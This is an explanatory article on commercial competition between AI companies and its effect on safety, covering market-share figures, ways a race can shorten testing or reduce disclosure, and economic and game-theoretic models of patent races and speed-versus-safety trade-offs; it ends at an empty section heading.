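# Commercial Competition Between AI Companies and Its Effect on Safety

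## What a commercial AI race is and how it could weaken safety

Commercial competition between AI companies is the rivalry among firms that build and sell general-purpose AI models. It becomes a race when a company earns more by being first than by releasing an equally good model later. Competition between frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest general capability reached so far, matters most for safety. Many people inside and outside these companies believe that the race shortens safety testing and raises the risk of serious harm. Others think rivalry can raise safety standards, and some argue that a careful company has to race because its competitors will.

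The idea of a race comes from the economics of research and development. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a contest in which the first company to finish gains the most, the second less and the third less again. This assumes a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from arriving before rivals. An early firm may be able to patent its methods or keep them secret, tie customers to its product, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. But the advantage does not always exist. A later firm can use the leader's research without paying for it, and can enter the market knowing more about what customers want and regulators allow. Where latecomers do well, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to cut corners to achieve it.

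A race also does not need a finishing line. In what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race, companies compete to stay ahead, and the leader collects the rewards for as long as it leads. Whether a race has a finishing line matters for safety because customers and courts can punish a careless company only if they respond in time to hurt it. If one model gave a company a sudden and very large lead, their response might come too late.

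### The companies and what they compete for

In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), the analyst Connor Martin names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the four top AI companies. Meta, the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral also build general-purpose models.

AI companies compete for users, and OpenAI had a large early lead. Its chatbot ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by December 2025, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). The contest for business customers is closer, and the leader depends on the measure. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reports in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on connecting their own software to AI models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier Anthropic had 40% and Google 21%.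 Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, counts customers instead of dollars, using payment records from the corporate spending platform Ramp. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the name now used for xAI in the data. OpenAI leads in a small August survey that Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Of 162 companies that named a main platform for running AI agents, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. No company's position looks secure on these figures, which gives even the leaders a reason to hurry.

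AI companies also compete for staff and capital. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes recruits who choose between Anthropic and its rivals partly on the basis of the companies' safety practices. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's reading of the company's prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026), puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The companies are also seeking money from the same stock market within a short period. SpaceX listed in June 2026, Anthropic filed in October, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.

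The last prize is being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. AGI is the closest thing the industry has to a finish line, especially if AI models then build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

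### Four routes from rivalry to weaker safety

This competition is not inherently bad for safety. Kharazian found that the average price of using AI models fell 21% in one month, which benefits customers. The worry is a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safety standards because its rivals do or may do so. This could happen in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

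The most familiar way a race could weaken safety is by reducing the time spent on testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, points out that a company that holds a model back for further tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Evidence of this effect would be shorter pre-release testing when a rival's launch is near, for models at least as capable as their predecessors. Testing time includes the days outside testers get with a model as well as the company's own.

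Rivalry could also take money and computing power away from safety work. Askell and colleagues reason that a profit-seeking company funds safety only up to the point where the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. A close race raises the return on speed, so that point comes sooner. Internal budgets would show this effect if the share of chips and staff hours given to safety fell after a competitor caught up. But that share could mislead, because a company that triples its total computing power can double the amount it gives to safety while the share falls by a third.

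A company may instead test thoroughly, find a hazard and release the model anyway. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant expected market forces to push firms into releases that the firms themselves believed would probably do outsized harm. Strong evidence of this would be a record, written before the launch, that describes the known risk and gives a rival's position as a reason to proceed. Public warnings are weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic has told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This shows that the company knows of the danger and continues, but not that it would stop if it had no competitors. The warning is also limited as evidence because lawyers list every risk they can think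 of in a prospectus.

The remaining route by which competition could weaken safety is reduced disclosure. Developers know which safety problems arose in training and how a model did on internal tests, but commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share this information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Signs of this effect would be system cards (the documents in which companies report a model's tests, risks and safeguards) that came out later than before or no longer included details a competitor could use. A company's silence alone is weak evidence of competitive pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies graded on safety by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strong action on AI risk, completed the institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek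 and Mistral did not respond. All nine face competition, so competition alone cannot explain why some answered and others did not. Reduced disclosure also hides evidence for the other three routes.

### Two games with different remedies

Whether companies could escape a race to the bottom depends on what each would gain by rushing. The tables below use game theory to show this for two companies, A and B, which each either test a model fully or rush it out. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each company, with A's payoff first. They include harm to the public only to the extent that it also hurts the company.

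In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing past a careful rival is the best outcome of all:

| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests fully, A gets 4 points by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. Either way, A gets one more point by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each if both had tested fully. This is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither company can do better by changing only its own.

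A stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while each is tempted to go after a hare alone. The only payoff that changes for each company is the one for rushing past a careful rival, which falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because customers distrust the hasty product or a court makes the company pay for the damage.

| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
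| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A rushes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by copying B. Both companies testing fully is an equilibrium, and so is both rushing. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will test fully with probability *p*, testing brings A 3*p* on average, and rushing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Testing is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. A credible sign that B is not rushing, such as a report from inspectors inside the company, could be enough to raise *p* above that level.

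The same assurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where the average payoff is 3*p* for testing and 3*p* + 1 for rushing, so a company gains by rushing even if it is certain its rival will test. Making testing the better choice requires changing the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 point for rushing would do this whatever the other company did, but if inspectors caught only half of all offences, the fine would have to exceed 2 points. Repetition can also reduce the incentive to rush without a regulator, since a company that expects retaliation in the next round has less to gain by rushing in this one.

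Askell and colleagues concede that real companies choose among many levels of care, may cut safety without meaning to, and may be unable to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. Which game AI companies are playing remains in dispute, and the two games are easy to confuse. Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations piece, says the companies are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma because neither wants to slow down without some assurance about the other, but assurance is the remedy for a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

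### The comparison with a company that has no rivals

A company may spend less time testing its models for reasons other than competition. Suppose it tested them for 60 days one year and 20 days the next, while a competitor was catching up. If automated tests alone would have cut the period to 25 days, rivalry could explain at most 5 days of the 40-day reduction. The newer model may also have been a small update to one the company had already examined, leaving less to test.

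Investor pressure is harder to separate from competition. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes winning market share and attracting investors' cash as a single race. The two do overlap, since shareholders worry about slow releases partly because a rival may take the customers. But a monopolist that had promised to buy $800 billion of computing power would also need revenue quickly. It would also neglect some risks, and could spend too little on safety, because many harms from AI are externalities, meaning they fall on people other than those who make the decision.

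Measuring the effect of competition therefore requires comparing what a company did with what it would have done without rivals, which nobody can observe. Researchers can compare a company before and after a competitor appears, or its launches in crowded and quiet months, but competitors tend to appear when the technology is moving fast for everyone, which could also explain any difference. Competition could even improve safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition does not always reduce safety, and that its effects on evaluation, safety margins and timing have to be established for each setting. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", but he also believes in a race to the top, in which one firm's safer practice leads others to adopt it.

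Each kind of evidence supplies part of the missing comparison. An economic model can simply leave out the rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from a full stop to full speed, and examines when profit alone would lead them to slow down. The result follows from assumptions that real companies may not fit. Laboratory games show how real people respond to competitive pressure, but the experimenter sets the stakes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual caution therefore yields more points on average only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%.

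Researchers can study real firms and decades of accident records in other industries, but applying the lessons to AI is difficult. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain by reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom mainly because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. AI companies may not face the same pressures.

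Evidence from the AI companies themselves bears more directly on the question but is harder to interpret. Release dates are public and exact, and they can show that launches cluster, but not what testing came before them. Employees can describe motives, and more than 1,200 of them cited "intense competitive pressure" in a 2026 petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, but those who speak up may not be typical. Company documents record promises. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit, but only the company's conduct can show how it strikes that balance when a rival is about to launch. Cases of restraint are the closest evidence of such conduct. One company that holds back a finished model at real cost is enough to refute the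 claim that no company can, but we need many more cases to learn how often companies do so and what they do when the cost is high.

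## Economic models of research and patent races

Around 1980, economists began modeling research races to work out how much competition an industry needs to innovate well. Their standard case is a patent race, in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the first can profit from it. These models show how much faster firms work, and how much more they spend, when they have rivals.

### What one firm spends when others are racing

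In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979), each firm decides only how much to spend at the start. Spending *x* gives it a success rate *h*(*x*). This is a hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that the firm makes the invention, given that it has not made it yet. Its rivals together succeed at rate *a*. The winner gets a prize and everyone else gets nothing. Loury treats the prize as a permanent flow of profit, but the algebra is simpler if *V* stands for its whole value on the day of the invention, as in *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985).

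The expected payoff follows in three steps. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time *t* is e^(−(*a* + *h*)*t*). If nobody has, the firm wins in the next instant d*t* with probability *h* d*t*. And a prize received at time *t* is worth only e^(−*rt*) of its value today, where *r* is the discount rate. Multiplying these together and adding up over all future dates gives *hV*/(*r* + *a* + *h*), so the firm's expected payoff is

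*hV*/(*r* + *a* + *h*) − *x*.

The discount rate and the rivals' success rate enter the formula in the same way. To the firm, a rival is like extra impatience, because every month of delay is another month in which it could lose the prize. The best *x* is the point where one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected prize:

*h*′(*x*)*V*(*r* + *a*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*)² = 1,

where *h*′(*x*) is the gain in the success rate from that dollar.

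Suppose *h* is 0.1 times the square root of *x*, *V* is 100 and *r* is 0.1. With *n* identical firms, *a* equals (*n* − 1)*h*. Writing *s* for the square root of *x*, the condition becomes 50(1 + (*n* − 1)*s*) = *s*(1 + *ns*)². Solving it for one, two and three firms gives these results:

| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected wait in years | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
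| 1 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 24.6 | 1.4 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 31.6 | 1.0 | 19.7 |

The first rival makes a firm spend more, and the second makes it spend less. A stronger threat from rivals raises a firm's best spending as long as its own success rate *h* is above *a* + *r*. For a lone firm, *h* is 0.30 a year and *a* + *r* is only 0.1, so it has a lot to protect and a good chance of protecting it. With two firms, *h* is 0.35 and *a* + *r* is 0.45, so further rivals mostly make it more likely that the money is wasted. Loury proves that, in general, each firm spends less as the number of firms grows from two upwards, but the total success rate still rises and the invention arrives sooner.

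For the firms as a group, the race also wastes money and attracts too many entrants. Two firms that wanted to maximise their combined profit would spend 4.0 each and wait 2.5 years on average. When they compete, they spend three times as much to save about 13 months, because each counts its own better chance of winning and ignores the equal loss to the other. A third firm expects a profit of 19.7, but its entry lowers the industry's combined profit by about 4. The earlier invention could still be worth the extra spending if customers gain much more from it than the winner earns, but Loury does not consider that possibility.

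The firms in this example keep some of the profit because one that spends less can still win by luck. In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz examined a race without luck, in which the biggest spender is certain to invent first. Vickers explains that no fixed pair of budgets is stable in such a race, because a firm can always beat its rival by spending slightly more. One solution is for the firms to choose their budgets at random. With two firms, each is equally likely to spend any amount between nothing and the full value of the prize, so on average their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Dasgupta and Stiglitz instead let one firm commit to its budget first. That firm spends the full value of the prize and the others stay out, so again no profit is left.

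### Paying as the race goes on

In Loury's model, firms pay everything at the start. Lee and Wilde's reformulation of it, *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), makes *x* a yearly cost that stops when somebody wins. If we leave out a fixed entry cost, the payoff becomes (*hV* − *x*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*). With the numbers used above, spending per firm is 5.4 a year for a lone firm, 12.9 with two firms and 16.7 with three. Each extra rival makes every firm spend more, whereas in Loury's model firms ease off once there are two.

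This happens because a firm with more rivals gives up less by winning. The winner receives 100 but loses the value of continuing the race, which is 53.7 for a lone firm, 28.1 for each of two firms and 18.2 for each of three. The net gain from winning therefore rises from 46.3 to 71.9 to 81.8, and effort rises with it. In Loury's version, the risk of losing money already spent outweighs this effect, whereas here a firm that loses can at least stop spending.

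Vickers thinks calling this a reversal is misleading, because one model measures a lump sum and the other a rate of spending. A firm that spends faster also spends for a shorter time. In the example, each firm's expected discounted total spending falls from 16.2 to 15.8 when a second firm joins, and to 12.6 when a third does.

AI companies have both fixed and running costs. They commit to computing power years ahead, which resembles Loury's lump sum, and they pay researchers as they go. Vickers models a fixed cost for laboratories and a running cost for researchers, and finds that extra rivals could lead each firm to spend more or less. So we can't tell from patent-race theory whether Anthropic would spend less if xAI left the market. In both of the simpler models, though, the industry as a whole moves faster with more firms in it.

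### Incumbents and challengers

These firms start out equal, but in many races one firm already dominates the market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that such an incumbent will outbid any challenger. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100, and that if a challenger wins the patent and enters, the two firms are worth 40 each. The challenger will pay up to 40 for the patent. The incumbent will pay up to 60, the amount it loses if the challenger enters. It can therefore buy the patent for 40 and keep its monopoly, perhaps without ever using the invention.

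The argument weakens quickly if there are several ways into the market. If either of two patents would let the challenger in, the incumbent has to pay 40 for each, and the total of 80 is more than it gains by keeping its monopoly. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, adds that if firms can sell patents to each other, a challenger that is better at research always wins the race, although one firm still ends up with the market. Vickers doubts that competition authorities would often allow such a sale.

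Jennifer Reinganum replied to Gilbert and Newbery in 1983 with a model in which success is uncertain and firms keep spending until one of them succeeds. Her incumbent earns money from its old product until somebody invents the new one, so it has less reason to hurry than a challenger does. If the incumbent in the two-firm example with running costs earns 5 a year from a product that the invention will make worthless, it now spends 10.7 a year and the challenger spends 12.5. This gives the challenger a 52% chance of winning. The challenger's advantage is small, and it can disappear for a lesser invention that would leave the incumbent some of its market to defend.

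Reinganum attributed the disagreement to uncertainty. Vickers attributes much of it to the order of moves. Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent in effect commits itself first, while Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. Vickers concludes that no order is satisfactory if each firm gets only one move, and that a better model would let firms react to each other during the race.

### Close races and firms that give up

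No firm can be ahead in Loury's race, because a firm that has worked for five years is no closer to success than on its first day. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that this is hardly a race, and make success depend on accumulated experience. Suppose the prize is large enough to pay for one research programme but not for two. If the follower can never overtake the leader in experience, even a tiny head start decides the contest. Both firms can foresee that the leader will be first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile whatever the other does. The follower would then have to quit, so it never starts.

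Competition survives if the follower can leapfrog the leader. The follower can do this through a lucky breakthrough at an intermediate stage, or because firms learn of each other's progress late. Fudenberg and colleagues model the second case. In each period, a firm can advance one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost, without seeing what its rival is doing in that period. Near the finish, tied firms both take two steps. A firm one step behind sometimes takes two steps and sometimes quits, and the leader varies its pace so that the follower can't predict it. A firm two steps behind drops out, and the leader then slows to one step at a time. The shorter the delay in seeing a rival's progress, the smaller the gap at which the follower gives up.

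*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) reaches a similar result for a race without uncertainty, where the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) shows that the follower keeps competing when the race is uncertain. The leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows. Kassab and Xie (2025) found the same ranking in a laboratory experiment, where tied players invested the most, leaders invested less, and followers invested the least.

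The gap between companies is a more useful measure of competitive pressure than the number of companies. Six companies, one of them far ahead, may race less than two that are level.

### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) tested the link between competition and innovation on 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. Innovation peaked near the middle of the sample, at an average margin of about 5% after the cost of capital.

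Their explanation depends on the difference between what a firm earns before and after an innovation. When firms are level, competition lowers their current profits, which gives them a reason to innovate and get ahead. A firm that has fallen behind already earns little, so competition mainly reduces its reward for catching up. The first effect tends to dominate when competition is weak, because more industries then have level firms, whereas fierce competition leaves more industries with a clear leader and discouraged followers.

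Innovation can change how competitive an industry is, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition on innovation. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes that governments had imposed for other reasons, including privatisations and the European single market, and found the same curve. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the curve again had the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that more competition does not always mean more innovation. We can't use it to place the AI industry on the curve, because patents are a poor guide to how fast companies release models.

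### How well the models fit AI

*The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum, 1989) explains that the simplest models assume the first firm to invent takes the whole reward, while the others get nothing and learn nothing from the invention. None of these assumptions holds for AI, because no patent covers the idea of a frontier model, several companies sell similar models at once, and their methods spread through publications and departing staff.

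Firms spend much less on research when the loser gets part of the prize. In Loury's model with two firms and a total prize of 100, each firm spends 12.3 if the winner takes everything. If the loser can copy the invention at once and take 25, leaving the winner with 75, each firm spends 6.9 and the expected wait grows from 1.4 to 1.9 years. With an even split, each spends only 2.3, which is less than the 4.0 that would maximise their combined profit, because each would like the other to pay for the research. In this example, firms overspend only if the winner takes more than 60% of the prize. The prediction of overspending therefore depends on how large and lasting the first-mover advantage in AI is, which is an empirical question.

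Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adapts the theory to AI companies. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but does not guarantee it. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and there would be no race. Gan adds that actual releases come late and that companies keep some research private. Partial leaks may sustain a race by keeping followers within reach of the leader. Kassab and Xie's players invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over between them.

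AI companies also run one race after another, and the result of each shapes the next. Vickers models such a sequence for two firms and finds that fierce competition for customers can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can lead the firms to overtake each other repeatedly. This suggests that a price war may not keep the AI industry balanced.

Given these differences, Gilbert and Newbery's prediction that an incumbent will preempt challengers applies poorly to AI, because a challenger has many routes to a competitive model and the incumbent would have to block them all. The prediction that followers give up is also doubtful, because leaks help them catch up and rivals can't see each other's unreleased models. The prediction most likely to hold is that firms compete hardest when they are nearly level, as Anthropic and OpenAI are by one count of business customers.

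None of the classic models includes a danger to anyone outside the race. A firm chooses how much to spend, but it cannot cut testing short or cause an accident. When Loury finds that firms move too fast, he means that they waste money. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* departs from these models by letting research create a risk of disaster that all firms share.

Loury's model can still be used to estimate how much a firm loses by delaying. Suppose a firm in the example has finished its invention and holds it back for three months of tests while its rivals keep working at the rates in the table. A firm without rivals loses 2.5% of the prize from waiting alone. The expected loss is 10.7% with one rival and 17.1% with two. Whether the firm runs the tests anyway depends on how much a dangerous product would cost it, which the patent-race models leave out.

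## Models in which firms divide effort between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race in which each team chooses how careful to be, and a careless winner can cause a disaster that ruins everyone. Later models of AI races often start from this one and change one of its assumptions.

### Capability, caution and the chance of disaster

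Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum *μ*. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

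A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, enmity could simply be the profit that the loser misses rather than hatred. The maximum skill level, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is below 1, a team with no skill can beat any fully careful rival by dropping its precautions.

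Suppose two teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which is *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But its AI is now more dangerous by *ε* in the half of cases where it wins, an expected cost of *ε*/2. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

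*s* = *μ*/(2*e*),

or 1 if that is larger than 1. With *μ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, both teams choose 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the same reasoning gives *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1. More capable teams can be more cautious, and the more capable team always wins. With the same numbers, the winner's capability averages 1, its safety level averages 0.5, and the chance of disaster doubles to 50%.

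When both capabilities are public, only the leader's advantage in capability, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the follower gains by overtaking. A leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. On average, the chance of disaster is 52%.

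The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues give for any number of teams lead to these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

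### When more rivals add to the danger

More teams usually mean more danger in this model because a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. With *n* ignorant teams, cutting safety by *ε* still raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, but each team wins only one time in *n*. The safety level therefore drops to *μ*/(*en*), or 0.3 for five teams with the numbers above.

Adding teams can instead lower the chance of disaster when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take large risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%. If capabilities are public, adding the same three teams raises it from 10% to 22%, because the best two of five teams are more likely to be close in capability.

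Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams would usually reduce the danger, as would building trust between them and favouring research in which taking risks gains little. The case for mergers depends heavily on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, drops that assumption and gets the opposite result. In his model, every company ends up with a product, and the least restrained product determines whether a catastrophe happens. A company that is more careful than its most reckless rival becomes less competitive without making anyone safer, so all companies choose the same level of restraint, and the company that values winning most determines what that level can be.

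In Polborn's model, a company without rivals stays safe because it has no contest to win, and catastrophe is most likely with two competitors. In an example where the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two companies, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. It falls because, with more rivals, a slightly more powerful product is less likely to decide the contest, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the company that causes it. If product power has a much larger effect on who wins, the chances are 42%, 32% and 21%. All these figures are for the safest equilibrium, and there is always another in which every company is completely reckless.

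Which model fits AI better depends on how the danger arises. Several companies already sell similar AI systems, and any of them could cause an accident, as Polborn assumes. If the first AGI gave its owner a sudden and decisive lead, only the winner's precautions would matter, and extra competitors would be more worrying. A regulator who wanted to break up or merge AI companies for safety would need to know which case is closer to the truth.

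### Firms with limited resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety, whereas restraint requires no money or staff in Polborn's separate model. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

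A much simpler race than theirs, with invented numbers, behaves in the same way. Suppose *n* firms share the industry's resources equally, and that a firm using everything for speed would reach AGI at a rate of *R* a year. The chance of doom is half the share that the winner puts into speed. Safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while doom costs every firm 1. If a firm puts a share *z* into speed and each rival puts in *y*, its expected payoff is

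*R*[*z*(1 − *z*) − (*n* − 1)*y*²/2]/(*r* + *R*(*z* + (*n* − 1)*y*)),

where *r* is the discount rate. The term with *y*² is the danger from rivals. With *r* = 0.05 and a total of 0.5 a year for the industry, so that *R* = 0.5/*n*, the equilibria are:

| Firms | Share put into speed | Chance of doom when AGI arrives | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 12% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 43% | 21% | 0.15 |
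| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 56% | 28% | −0.11 |

The critical number in this example is three. With five firms, each expects to lose 0.11 and would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quit would expect to lose 0.23, because the other four would still expose it to doom and it would have no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches. According to the article, this may be why some AI leaders warn about the technology while building it. The reasoning assumes that a firm can't stop the others, and it is weaker if one firm's withdrawal would persuade its rivals to slow down.

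According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. In the simple race, this is because firms are impatient. Below the critical number, they expect to gain from AGI and hurry partly to collect the gain sooner. With more resources, AGI comes soon anyway, so they give a larger share to safety. Above the critical number, they expect to lose, and they hold back because a later loss matters less to them. With more resources, holding back delays AGI by less, so they shift towards speed. At the critical number, the expected payoff is zero, so its timing doesn't matter.

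The effect is small in this example. Giving each firm ten times the resources lowers the chance of doom from 21.4% to 20.2% with two firms and raises it from 27.8% to 28.5% with five. The effect also assumes that risk depends on the share of resources spent on safety. If the amount mattered instead, a firm with more resources could be both faster and safer.

Limiting access to chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes help, as can a way for a firm to commit to going slowly. If rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too. A binding industry-wide rule could serve the same purpose, so a company may support regulation out of self-interest.

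The assumption of a fixed pool is only partly realistic. Chips and experienced researchers are scarce, but a new AI company also attracts new capital to the industry. Even if newcomers bring their own resources, going from two firms to five in the simple race raises the chance of doom from 21% to 28%. This is mainly because each firm bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

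### What companies know about their rivals

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. For two teams that already know their own, learning each other's capability increases the danger when skill matters a lot. It can reduce the danger when both skill and enmity matter less, as in the third row of the table, where it falls from 56% to 42%. They therefore recommend more openness in some races and more secrecy in others, but concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

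In some models of a race, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They model states competing over a dangerous military technology, but the reasoning also applies to companies. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

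Two equally capable teams with an enmity of 1 take more precautions when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If both know they are level and the smallest lead wins, neither takes any precautions. If a lead of half a point on the score *c* − *s* wins 88% of the time, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it wins only 73% of the time, both take full precautions, because cutting corners no longer improves their chance of winning enough to justify the risk.

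News about a rival can therefore lower the risk, if companies learn that they are far apart and have less reason to compete, or raise it, if they learn that they are close and start cutting corners. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) simulated both effects in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft of the same work, with enmity set to 0.9 and *μ* to 1.44. Public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races, where a lead of half a point would win about 95% of the time. Races in which no company knew any capabilities, including its own, were at least as safe as either.

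The draft's advice on secrecy depends on what it takes to build advanced AI. If companies only need to scale up known methods, the company with the most computing power has a decisive lead, and it is safer for companies to hide how well they are doing. If success needs new ideas that nobody can predict, it is safer to share that information. But the teams in this model choose their safety level once and can't make agreements. Gan points out that in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms keep adjusting their pace, hidden capabilities make it harder for them to slow down together. The case for secrecy is weak if companies could use the same information to check that a rival is keeping an agreement.

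The draft also lets the loser's AI cause harm, by making the overall risk depend on a weighted average of both teams' precautions. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases, because losers tend to be less capable and to have cut more corners, and because each team is tempted to rely on the other's caution. Companies in Polborn's model can't rely on each other's caution, because one reckless product is enough to cause a catastrophe however careful the others are.

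### Does safety always cost speed?

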